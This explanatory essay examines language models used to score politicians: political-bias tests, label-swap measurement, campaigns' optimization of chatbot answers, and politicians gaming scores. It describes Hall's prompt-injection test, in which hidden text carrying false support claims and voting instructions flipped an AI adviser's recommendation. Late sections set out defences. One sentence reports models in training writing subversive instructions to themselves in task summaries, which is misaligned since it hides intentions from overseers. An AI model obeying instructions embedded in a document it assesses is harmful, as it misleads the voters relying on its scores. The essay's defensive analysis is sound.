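Another way to measure a model's politics is to have it vote on real bills. For the experiment in which models pretended to be members of the House, the same researchers used 1,221 floor votes that 1,327 members of Congress had cast since January 2007. They asked 43 models to vote yes, vote no or abstain on each one, then used the models' and legislators' votes together to estimate everyone's ideal point, or position on a political map. A model that often voted with Republicans would appear near them.

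The map's horizontal axis separates the parties almost completely, and the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between them. GPT-5.4 was among the most conservative models. The parties overlap a lot on the vertical axis, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights and social justice. The researchers concluded that models are moderate on partisan issues but more liberal on civil rights than most Democrats in Congress.

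Both parts of that conclusion call for some caution. The paper describes the upper end of the vertical axis as conservative, then places most models both "well above the Republican distribution" and on the liberal side of the typical Democrat. This contradiction makes the claim about civil rights less certain than the headline suggests.

The moderation may also be partly an illusion. As the researchers point out, the text of a bill rarely makes clear which side it favours, so the models' votes scatter. A model that voted at random would agree with each party about equally often and would look moderate too. They describe the models' votes as split roughly evenly between the parties, but their own figures point to a stronger pattern. They coded a vote as +1 if it matched the Republican majority and −1 if it matched the Democratic one. The variance of such votes is

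variance = 4 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share cast with one of the parties. The median variance for models was 0.66, which corresponds to siding with one party 79% of the time and the other 21%. For legislators, measured against their own party, it was 0.19, or about 95% loyalty.

The models looked quite different when the researchers asked them 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. Every model's answers placed it on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models when it voted as a legislator and one of the most liberal when it answered as a voter. A publisher who chose or rejected it for its apparent politics would have been relying on the format of the test.

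Tests on motions from European parliaments also gave mixed results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. It used only the clauses that propose action, because preambles often contain persuasive language. The models mostly came out centrist or centre-left in all three countries, but on cultural questions in the Netherlands they were closer to the Christian Democrats than to the progressive parties whose economic positions they shared. Most of the models were small or are now old, so their exact positions matter less than how their lean varied by country and subject.

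### Slant as people see it

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked people to read models' answers to political questions and judge whether each favoured Democrats or Republicans. They studied written answers because voters encounter these more often than a model's votes. Readers generally saw a slant to the left.

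Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, argue that AI responses should do more than avoid slant, because a refusal has no slant and helps nobody. They consider only responses that can't gain approval from one side without losing it from the other, and define the neutral response as the one among these that both sides approve of most equally. To test this, they had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses about 20 disputed issues from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

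| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, Grok's default answers look the most even, but they pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, and they rarely came close to the highest approval available from both sides. A similar pattern appeared when *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* replayed real users' political questions to five models and had three other models classify the answers. Grok 4.1 Fast had the smallest liberal lean of the five, at 7 percentage points, but also the second-smallest share of neutral answers. The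 classifying models agreed with each other only modestly (kappa of 0.38), so small differences between the five models mean little.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish tests of their own models. Anthropic's test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the quality of the two answers. This is more relevant to scoring politicians than a questionnaire is, because it compares how the model treats the two sides. But Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests don't define terms such as "bias" and "balance" rigorously, cover only a single American liberal–conservative divide, and don't use human judges. Writing equally good answers for both sides is also a different task from giving politicians the scores their records deserve.

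### Why opinions are the wrong thing to measure

A model's bias toward gun control doesn't affect a score if the model correctly identifies that a bill loosens gun laws and that the platform favors loosening them.

There is some evidence that models can separate the two. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compares five models' ratings of how partisan 250 news segments were with ratings by people. Grok-4.1-fast, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite have different political reputations, but their ratings explained almost the same share of the variation in the human ones, between 82% and 84%. The ratings from two models with downloadable weights explained about 75%. This agreement doesn't rule out a constant tilt, because if a model placed every segment ten points too close to the Republicans, its ratings would still rise and fall with the human ones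 just as well.

Opinions can still affect a score where the rubric is vague. Suppose a platform promises to "protect the right to vote" and a bill requires voters to show identification. Conservatives tend to see such a law as protecting elections, while liberals tend to see it as keeping eligible people from voting. The platform's wording doesn't say which view applies, so a model may use whichever was more common in its training. Every legislator who voted for the bill then gains or loses a point because of an opinion that isn't in the rubric. With a more precise instruction, such as "count identification requirements as supporting this plank", the model doesn't have to choose between the two views.

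Questionnaires are therefore useful mainly as a warning. If a model gives strongly one-sided answers on policing, for example, a publisher should check the policing parts of the rubric for vague wording and have people review more of the model's ratings on that topic.

### The label-swap test

A label-swap test measures unequal treatment directly. After the model has scored each record under two different parties or names, the evaluator calculates

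label effect = average of (score with label A − score with label B)

Here is a small example with four invented records:

| Record | Score when labelled Democrat | Score when labelled Republican | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 68 | +4 |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 3 | 81 | 75 | +6 |
| 4 | 40 | 42 | −2 |

The label effect is 8 ÷ 4, or 2 points in favour of Democrats. With four records, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 100 records and the same spread of differences, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and a 2-point effect would be clear evidence of bias.

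The average can hide effects that cancel out. If the Democratic label adds 10 points to records on abortion and removes 10 from an equal number of records on taxes, the label effect is zero, although the model treated every politician unfairly. An evaluator should also report the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction, which is 3 points in the table. Because a model's scores may vary between runs on the same input, the evaluator should also score each record twice with the same label to see how much of the difference occurs without a label change.

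*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* tested whether naming a party changes how language models label political statements. Four models labelled 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy," as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Each model labelled every statement five times, once without a party name and once with each of four party names. Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely. Adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made "positive" 15.9 points less likely and "negative" 17.2 points more likely.

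The names of the two large centrist parties had smaller effects in the expected directions. In the original experiment, human coders reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers probably don't apply to current models.

It's debatable whether all of this is bias. "A modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything, and which party wrote it is evidence of what it means. A yes vote, however, has the same legal effect whoever casts it, so the label effect should be zero in a score based on votes. If an index also judges rhetoric, as the Builders Index does, its developers have to decide whether the model may use the speaker's party to interpret an ambiguous remark. If it may, a politician will sometimes get a lower score because of what colleagues have said.

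Other experiments on attribution give mixed results. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses a test by Germani and Spitale in which a model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when no author was named, but at 0% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The rating seems to have fallen because the opinion was unexpected from that speaker. This would be a serious fault in a scorer, because politicians who break with their party also take unexpected positions, and voters have most to learn from a score in those cases.

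In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that models' ratings were much more stable. They asked 505 people and three recent models to judge the logic of news comments labelled as written by a person, an AI or both. People were more forgiving of bad arguments that they thought a person had written, while the models' ratings hardly changed with the label. But the labels weren't political, and the researchers deliberately chose uncontroversial topics.

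There is still little evidence on whether current models score real parties even-handedly. Chen and colleagues reported that the models in their European study were biased against right-wing conservative parties when prompts named those parties. Peters and colleagues tested newer models and, in one version of the test, replaced the names of German and Dutch parties with labels such as "Party A". They concluded that the models' mistakes depended partly on which party the prompt named.

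### What the label-swap test misses

Hiding a politician's party from the model may not work, because the text itself can reveal it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, examined the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one random tweet from each party, a single direction in that activity would correctly identify which tweet came from which party 94.5% of the time. A model that reads speeches without names can therefore often still detect the speaker's party. Voting records also reveal it, since few Democrats vote like Republicans.

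The test also can't detect errors unrelated to party labels. If a model misreads every gun bill in the same way, swapping the labels won't change the scores, but the party that votes together on guns may still lose points. Measuring error rates separately for each party would reveal such mistakes.

Language models can make more errors on some parties than on others. In the Austrian experiment, GPT-4o's agreement with human coders was 0.68 (on a measure similar to kappa) when statements carried the Social Democrats' name, but 0.37 when they carried the Freedom Party's. Translation is another source of error when scoring politicians across languages. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes earlier work in which models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the Greens, the radical left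 and the far right.

Peters and colleagues found that all three of their models sometimes softened parties' rhetoric, GPT-5.4 most of all. An index that penalises personal attacks would then score the politicians who make the harshest ones too high. Even if the models softened every party's rhetoric equally, this could still favour the party whose members are ruder.

### Voting advice in Japan

The Japanese experiment on voting advice shows a kind of favouritism that a left–right test would miss. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) ran it in the last week of the campaign for the February 2026 election and reported it in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* They built 1,100 voter profiles by combining two genders, 11 regions, urban or rural homes, and 25 policy conditions. In 24 of these conditions the voter held a left- or right-leaning view on one of 12 issues, and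 in the other the voter gave no view. Five models searched the web and recommended one of 11 parties to each profile, on up to seven days, which produced the study's 36,300 synthetic voters.

When voters stated no view, three of the five models recommended the conservative governing Liberal Democratic Party 41% to 50% of the time, and the other two mostly declined to answer, so the models showed no general bias to the left. But when voters gave a left-leaning view, the models often recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of seats in the lower house, according to *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. The table shows how many percentage points each view added to the Communist Party's chance of being recommended, compared with stating no view.

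| Voter's view | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Don't amend the constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +9 | +48 | +44 | +28 |
| Remove the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |
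| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 |

The last two rows are exceptions to the paper's summary that left-leaning views made the models converge on recommending the Communists. GPT-5 Mini recommended the Liberal Democrats to most voters who wanted more foreign workers.

A small party can be a voter's best match, but other parties matched these voters as well as the Communist Party did. On every issue where the Communist Party took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same one, usually the Social Democratic Party and often Reiwa. On relations with China, the Communist Party said it was neither for nor against strengthening them, while the Social Democrats were in favour. Even so, GPT-5 Mini's recommendations of the Communists rose by 60 points when a voter wanted closer relations.

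Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern mainly to what models can read. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, is free online and looks like any other news site. But Japan's newspaper publishers have asked AI companies to respect technical blocks on the programs that collect web pages, and the newspapers Asahi and Nikkei have sued the AI search company Perplexity. The Communist Party's website was among the most cited sources for most of the models that gave links. In a separate test, models often labelled the party's newspaper as news media instead of public relations. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that this isn't plainly a mistake, because the site does publish news articles.

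Miyazaki and Hall's own data suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, which it could apparently still reach, yet it had some of the strongest tendencies to recommend the Communist Party. Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test in March with newer models. Left-leaning views raised GPT-5.4's recommendations of the Communist Party by 56 points with web search on and by 60 with it off. Claude Opus 4.6's results also barely changed when search was turned off. Open web pages may have influenced these models earlier, through their training data. The models may also associate the Communist Party with left-wing positions more strongly than they do its smaller rivals. For GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, turning off search weakened the pattern considerably, so web access probably explains part of it.

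Refusals weren't even-handed either. GPT-5 Mini declined to advise 21% of voters with right-leaning views and 16% of those with left-leaning views. It declined to advise 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers.

The format of the question probably made the favouritism worse. A voter who gives one opinion may fit three parties equally well, but the models had to name one. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) uses a similar format for Germany's 2025 election, giving Gemini each person's views on three issues and asking for "only one political party name, and nothing else". If an assistant always breaks ties in favour of the same party, that party gets all the voters whom several parties should share. Reporting the tie would avoid this. Scores have the same problem in a primary, where two candidates may have nearly identical records but one has a much better website, perhaps because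 the campaign built it with AI in mind.

### Equal treatment and equal averages

Ahler and Broockman compared House votes with district opinion and found that Democrats averaged 69% agreement and Republicans 52%. An AI score that reproduced those figures would look biased against Republicans, but the gap might come from how the members voted, which bills the survey asked about, or errors in estimating district opinion.

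Suppose the publisher adds 17 points to every Republican's score so that the parties' averages match. A Democrat and a Republican who each sided with their district on 60% of votes would then score 60 and 77, so the publisher would have matched the averages by treating identical records differently.

Equal averages can also conceal bias. If one party's members deserve an average of 70 and the other's deserve 60, a model that takes 10 points off for the first party's label will give both an average of 60. The model would look fair from the averages alone, but a label-swap test would reveal the 10-point penalty.

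A model that ignores party labels can still change the gap between the parties' scores. Random misreadings pull scores towards 50, so they lower the scores of a party whose members deserve 90 by several points but don't change those of a party whose members deserve 50. A publisher who wants to treat the parties fairly therefore also has to keep the error rate low or correct for it.

If the parties' average scores differ even though the label effect is close to zero and the model misreads each party's bills equally rarely, the remaining gap comes from the politicians' conduct or from the publisher's choice of yardstick and votes. Readers can dispute those choices. They may conclude that the yardstick favours one party, which is a fair criticism of the publisher but not evidence that the model is biased.

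### Whether neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. People disagree about what neutrality means, and training data, algorithms and interactions with users all introduce bias. Fisher and colleagues recommend that developers try to approximate neutrality instead.

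The argument is even stronger for scores than for conversation. A chatbot can set out both sides of the abortion debate, but a score has to count a vote on abortion as a plus, a minus or nothing. Even leaving the vote out helps the politicians whose position on it was unpopular. A government order that AI be "ideologically neutral", such as the one the White House issued for its contractors in July 2025, can't settle which of these a publisher should choose.

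A narrower form of neutrality may still be possible, in which the same vote counts the same whoever cast it. Evaluators can measure the label effect, and developers can work towards reducing it to zero, without agreeing about abortion.

Stray and colleagues found that people who disagree about an issue can still approve of the same answer to a question about it. A publisher of accountability scores could ask people from both sides to approve the rubric before anyone sees the results. Approval of the scores themselves would be a poor goal, because supporters of a politician who broke promises will dislike an accurate score. Some people would refuse any compromise, even on the rubric. One participant in the study objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because there were "not two sides" to the question.

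Another reply is to admit the bias and publish the rubric. A reader who knows that a group counts every tax increase as a minus can discount the score or reverse it. This works well when the rubric is precise enough for an opponent to apply it and get the same numbers, but less well when it consists of a few broad principles, because the model then supplies the rest of the criteria and nobody can read them.

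Voters could also use several openly partisan scorers, as they already can with the League of Conservation Voters and CPAC. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, but they would prefer some widely trusted sources to rival ones that are each trusted by only one side. Rival scorers also provide less of a check on each other if they all use the same model. If the model misreads a bill, a conservative group and a liberal group with opposite rubrics will both publish wrong scores, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

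Refusing to judge candidates' claims isn't neutral, because it favours candidates who make false ones. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall describes models that try to avoid accusations of bias by repeating claims without checking them against the candidates' records. Hall suggests that an adviser should answer questions of fact from the evidence and leave questions of value to the voter.

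Scorers could divide the work in the same way. A model would first list what each bill does, for example that it raises the sales tax by one percentage point or shortens the waiting period for buying a gun. Groups with different politics would share this list, and each would apply its own rubric to decide which effects are good. Conservatives and liberals would each look for errors in the list that hurt their own party, including errors the other side might prefer to leave in.

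## How campaigns can change what a model reads

A model that treats every party alike can still give a candidate an undeserved score if the candidate's staff wrote most of what the model read about the candidate. During the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns began deliberately writing and placing web content so that AI assistants would repeat it, which consultants call answer engine optimization or generative engine optimization. Some of this work only supplies facts that the assistants lacked, which can make a score more accurate, but some of it raises a politician's score without any change in what the politician has done.

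### From a web page to a score

When a voter asks an assistant to compare candidates, a campaign's page can affect the answer by this route:

1. The campaign publishes the page on its own site, or adds material to a site such as Wikipedia.
2. A search engine or an AI company's crawler (a program that collects web pages) copies the page, and the assistant's search finds it.
3. The assistant selects a handful of search results as sources.
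4. The model summarises what those sources say about each candidate.
5. The model judges the candidates against the voter's positions.

Campaigns have the most control over publication, and changes can take effect quickly. Caucus AI, a company that tracks what chatbots tell voters, found that new Wikipedia content took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer, according to a New York Times story republished by The Straits Times as *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Wikipedia's editors may later remove a slanted addition, but some voters may have read it by then.

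Chatbots use ordinary web searches to find material, so a page also has to rank well in those searches, according to Jordan Haines in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). Haines is chief technology officer of Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits young candidates. The group found that chatbots often left out news outlets that charge for access or have sued AI companies, according to a NOTUS report in Stocktonia, a local news site in California. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual accuracy were set up to be easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones. A campaign's page has less competition when the local newspaper is missing from the search results.

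The Center for Campaign Innovation examined which sources chatbots cited in 3,816 answers about 161 candidates for Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026). Campaign websites appeared in 55% of the answers but made up 15% of the 24,555 citations, while regional press made up about 30%. States United found in its own tests that Wikipedia was the dominant source for questions about candidates.

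A model's choice of sources also depends on who is asking. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the midterms from fixed search results, while only a short stored note about the user changed. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. So if a campaign places a story in a partisan outlet, assistants may cite it to users who prefer that outlet, and an auditor who tests with an account that has no stored notes could miss this.

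Chatbots seem more likely to include a page's contents in their summaries if the page is clearly organised. The AI-marketing company Evertune found that chatbots kept returning to the campaign pages of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because the pages were detailed and clearly labelled. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study. Chatbots sometimes repeat slogans too. When Caucus AI asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, all three cited her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom."

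### Little-known candidates and local races

One more page barely changes what a model finds about a senator with thousands of news stories, but it could make up a quarter of what the model finds about a candidate who previously had only three pages online.

Chatbots gave uncertain answers about whether the board of the Denver area's regional transit district was an elected office. A candidate for the board arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, so that the site would list the race. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) presents this as an example of campaigns shaping chatbots' answers, but voters benefited too. Run for Something found that, for a time, chatbots asked about Mississippi's U.S. Senate race did not list the Democrat. Finn, Bell and colleagues found in *The 2026 Midterms* that generative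 AI tends to skew its answers towards national politics, which leaves local races with even less material.

Opponents can also exploit a candidate's obscurity. If a rival's supporters write the only detailed page about a candidate, a model has nothing to check it against.

In a race with plenty of coverage, spending heavily doesn't guarantee a campaign control over what chatbots say. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money in California's 2026 primary for governor and came third. In a case study, Run for Something found that chatbots ranked him sixth on working-class affordability, the cost of living and education funding, often citing Reddit threads alongside established newsrooms. The group considers those rankings a contributing factor in his defeat. But the rankings may have been reasonable, since a billionaire is not an obvious first choice for a voter who asks about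 working-class affordability.

### What campaigns tried in 2026

Dustin Lloyd ran in a Democratic primary for the Missouri House. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, and cited her focus on small businesses. Lloyd cared about small businesses too, but chatbots had found only basic information about him. After he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, the chatbot's answer favoured him.

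Lloyd's advice came from CampSight, a tool that Run for Something's political arm launched in June. According to Run for Something Action, CampSight asks the main chatbots questions that voters are likely to ask. It does this every day, in real browser sessions and from the standpoint of different kinds of voter. It combines the candidate's rankings, the tone of the answers and the candidate's share of mentions into one number, the GEOScore, and lists the changes predicted to help most. For Lloyd, these included clearer wording, better entries on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, and threads on Reddit.

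Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, proposed a more ambitious plan for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Reuters obtained the firm's presentation and described it in *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, which ran in The Jerusalem Post. Visigent would create hundreds of policy pages, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and produce material for YouTube and Reddit. It would then keep checking the chatbots' answers and changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. Fees for such work start at $5,000 a month and can reach $50,000 with paid media, and the presentation listed a possible $200,000 success fee. Reuters did not report that the campaign had adopted the plan, and the campaign did not respond to requests for comment.

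Lloyd's page was openly his own and gave voters relevant information they could check. But paid placements and Reddit posts can hide a campaign's involvement, so a model may treat one campaign's message as agreement among several independent sources.

### Whether optimization works

Haines told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. His organisation sells a tool for exercising that control. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University who studies AI and democracy, told the New York Times that the models change so unpredictably that the process is hard to control.

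Independent measurements give more support to Noveck. University of Illinois' *The Newest Techniques for Improving Visibility in LLM-Based Search* lists a visibility gain of up to about 40% for the original optimization methods of 2024. But when *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested rewriting methods on question answering and product recommendations, most were largely ineffective and many lowered a page's ranking. Moving a page nearer the top of the results the model receives, as traditional search optimization aims to do, worked significantly better. The gains also shrank as more competitors used the same methods. If candidates are like products in this respect, optimization would help most in a small race where only one campaign does it.

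Researchers disagree partly because they run the tests differently. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some tests let a method add only a short phrase, while others let it rewrite a whole page. This makes results hard to compare, because a bigger effect may reflect more freedom to edit. The difference matters for politics because inserting an invented endorsement is harmful, unlike moving a true sentence to the top of a page.

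In the Center for Campaign Innovation's study, answers that cited a candidate's own website were no more favourable to the candidate than other answers. The websites may still have influenced the answers, because candidates whose sites get cited may differ from other candidates, and an answer can repeat a campaign's framing without being more favourable.

Stories like Lloyd's are weak evidence because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. In the same study, a chatbot's favourability ratings matched only 66% of the time when researchers repeated a question. Suppose a chatbot recommends Lakins in 70% of conversations and Lloyd in 30%, and Lloyd's edits have no effect. Someone who asks once before the edits and once after still has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing the recommendation switch from Lakins to Lloyd. To reliably detect a rise in Lloyd's share from 30% to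 50%, a researcher would need to ask about 90 times before the edits and 90 times after. The researcher should also track similar candidates who made no edits, in case the chatbot itself had changed.

### An AI voting delegate

A campaign can also word a document to try to influence how the model judges it. Andrew Hall tried this on shareholder proposals, which a company's investors vote on much as citizens vote on ballot measures. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he describes two AI advisers.

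One adviser followed Hall's own views, which he had worked out with Claude Opus 4.5. When he asked it about a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, it recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. Hall then added text that people can't see but a model can read. The text contained false claims about who supported the proposal and instructions on how to vote, and the adviser changed its recommendation to yes.

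The other adviser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, imitated Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two firms that dominate professional advice on such votes. Hall wrote ISS's principles into the instructions and compared the model's recommendations with ISS's real ones on 35 proposals. With the right instructions, they agreed on more than 90%, or at least 32 of the 35, but small changes in wording shifted the agreement noticeably. Hall seems to have looked for the best wording on the same 35 proposals, so agreement on new ones could be lower. Even without that problem, 32 out of 35 is consistent with a true agreement rate of about 78% to 97%.

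A real sponsor would take a big risk by hiding text in a proposal, so Hall also tried visible additions. These easily swayed the model without ISS's principles, but the ISS version was much harder to sway, which suggests that a detailed rubric offers some protection. Still, Hall reversed the ISS version's recommendation on one proposal, about a report on Disney's diversity programmes, by adding a section that presented the subject as a priority for large investors.

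Hall reports individual reversals but no success rate, and both models are now well behind the best. He says that advanced models often detect hidden text and flag it as a problem, though it still sometimes works. Nobody seems to have published the same test on current models with bills or candidates' pages. Researchers still take the method seriously. Wen and colleagues include instructions to the model embedded in a source in their catalogue of optimization strategies, with examples from 2024 and 2026.

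Visible framing may be a bigger risk with bills than with shareholder proposals. Hall concedes that his extra section would look out of place in a proposal. But many bills open with "findings", where sponsors explain why the law is needed, and a claim that the bill protects small businesses would look normal there. Hall imagines a California ballot measure in 2028 whose drafters have tested the findings on the major models.

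### Scoring only official votes

The official record is the safest input because a campaign can rewrite its website but not last year's roll calls, though politicians can still change how they vote in future. Politicians also write the bills, so a publisher could remove the titles and findings before the model reads them. This would occasionally remove something useful, such as a stated purpose that clarifies an ambiguous clause.

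Challengers are at the greatest disadvantage, because most have no votes to score. Labandibar (2026), in *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, describes asking ChatGPT about Ohio's 7th congressional district. It gave a "neutral" comparison that listed the incumbent's committee assignments and accomplishments and pointed out that the challenger had no record. Labandibar volunteers to make candidates more visible to chatbots, so she isn't a disinterested source, and a record can hurt an incumbent as easily as help. But readers may well hold a missing record against the challenger.

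A scorer could leave the challenger unrated, explain why, and publish a separate comparison of both candidates' answers to the same questions. That comparison would measure only what the two candidates promise.

### Discounting self-description

An assistant that has to use the web can give less weight to what candidates write about themselves. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) instructs a model to judge how reliable each search result is before choosing what to cite. The model may use some results as evidence and others only as a fallback, and it must ignore the rest.

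Candidates' own pages are the best evidence of what they promise, but could go in the fallback group for questions about what they have done. For proposals, Hall similarly recommends discounting claims about who supports a measure and focusing on what it would require.

Discounting what campaigns say about themselves still affects candidates unevenly. Suppose a search finds nine independent pages and one campaign page about an incumbent, and one independent page and four campaign pages about a challenger. Ignoring the campaign pages removes 10% of the material on the incumbent and 80% of the material on the challenger. Discounting also works only if the model recognises self-description, which is difficult with paid placements and anonymous posts. Models can mistake even an openly partisan source for journalism, as they often did with the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper in Miyazaki and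 Hall's tests.

### Separating documents from instructions

Security researchers call text that overrides a model's instructions a prompt injection. The basic precaution is to remove invisible characters, put the document in a clearly marked part of the prompt, and tell the model to treat everything there as material to assess. This takes almost no effort and puts no candidate at a disadvantage. But a model may still sometimes follow instructions in the document, and the precaution does little against visible framing such as Hall's addition to the Disney proposal.

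A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the bill and fills in a form with fixed options, such as whether the bill raises, lowers or doesn't affect income tax. The second applies the rubric to the completed form without access to the bill, so the bill's wording can't influence it directly. A misleading bill can still lead the first model to choose a wrong option, and the form omits any effect its designers didn't foresee.

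Free-text summaries offer weaker protection than a form because instructions can survive in them. The programmer Simon Willison highlights a 2026 case in which OpenAI found that some models in training had written subversive instructions to themselves in the summaries that agents use to continue long tasks.

### Testing whether rewording changes a score

Hall suggests warning users when small changes in wording reverse a recommendation. A publisher could do this by producing several versions of each bill with the same legal effect but different titles, findings and tone, then scoring them all. If the rating changes, a person should read the bill, though a rating that stays the same can still be wrong. Scoring five versions of each bill in a session of 400 would take 2,000 readings, which is affordable with a language model. Checking that every version has the same legal effect would take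 more work.

For scores that draw on the web, a similar test measures how much a campaign contributes:

campaign effect = average score with the campaign's pages − average score without them

Each score should be averaged over many runs. Suppose an incumbent averages 71 with the campaign's pages and 70 without them, so the campaign has added one point. A challenger who averages 74 with their own campaign's pages may have no score without them. The 74 may still be accurate, but it would be based entirely on the challenger's own account, and voters should see that next to the score.

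### Showing the sources

Listing sources lets voters see who supplied the information, especially if the list labels campaign pages and paid placements. But few voters will open every link, and a long list may create more trust than it deserves. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports that in Forum AI's test of chatbots, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried errors. When a Marketplace reporter asked ChatGPT about Proposition 4, a campaign finance measure on the California ballot, it gave information about an old bond measure with the same name.

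Publishing a score's sources also shows campaigns which sites to try to influence. CampSight already offers clients a list of the sites that chatbots cite about them, including advocacy groups' scorecards. A publisher can't hide its sources from campaigns without also hiding the evidence from voters.

Voters can sometimes give an AI tool a source themselves instead of having it search the web. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that before a school board election, the Cornell professor David Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum to an AI tool and asked which candidate matched him most closely. This requires someone to hold and film a forum, and candidates can still make empty promises there. But a challenger without a voting record gets the same chance to speak as an incumbent, and neither gains anything by publishing more web pages.

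## How politicians can change their conduct to raise a score

Politicians can also raise a score by changing how they vote and speak and how often they attend. Sometimes voters want that change, as when a legislator starts turning up because a scorecard listed their absences. But a legislator might also start making ten-second speeches because a website counts speeches, which raises their score without improving their conduct.

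### Scored and unscored work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how rewarding one part of a job can make someone do the whole job worse. A teacher whose pay depends on test results, for example, may neglect whatever the test leaves out. Scores can do the same to politicians. Suppose a politician splits ten hours between scored work, such as floor votes, and unscored work, such as negotiating in committee. If s is the hours of scored work and u the hours of unscored work, then

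value to voters = √s + √u

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on one kind of work adds less than the hour before it. Voters therefore do best when the politician spends five hours on each kind, which gives a value of 4.47.

Now suppose that scored work brings the politician three times as much reward, perhaps because endorsements depend on it. The politician will try to maximise 3√s + √u instead. The best split is where s is nine (3²) times u, because a little more time on either kind of work would then bring the same extra reward.

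| Reward for scored work | Scored hours | Unscored hours | Value to voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for unscored work | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Twice as much | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Three times as much | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |

The politician works as long as before and gets a better score, while voters benefit about a tenth less. But a score may also make a lazy politician work harder. A politician who works four hours, split evenly, gives voters a benefit of 2.83. If a score pushes that politician to work ten hours, voters gain even if the hours are split nine to one.

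The example also assumes that the scored work is useful. If the politician spends the nine hours on padding, voters get only the value of the remaining hour, which is 1. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when important work is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward for easily measured work. A scorecard's publisher could do this by not tying endorsements or money to differences of a few points.

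### Activity rankings in Britain

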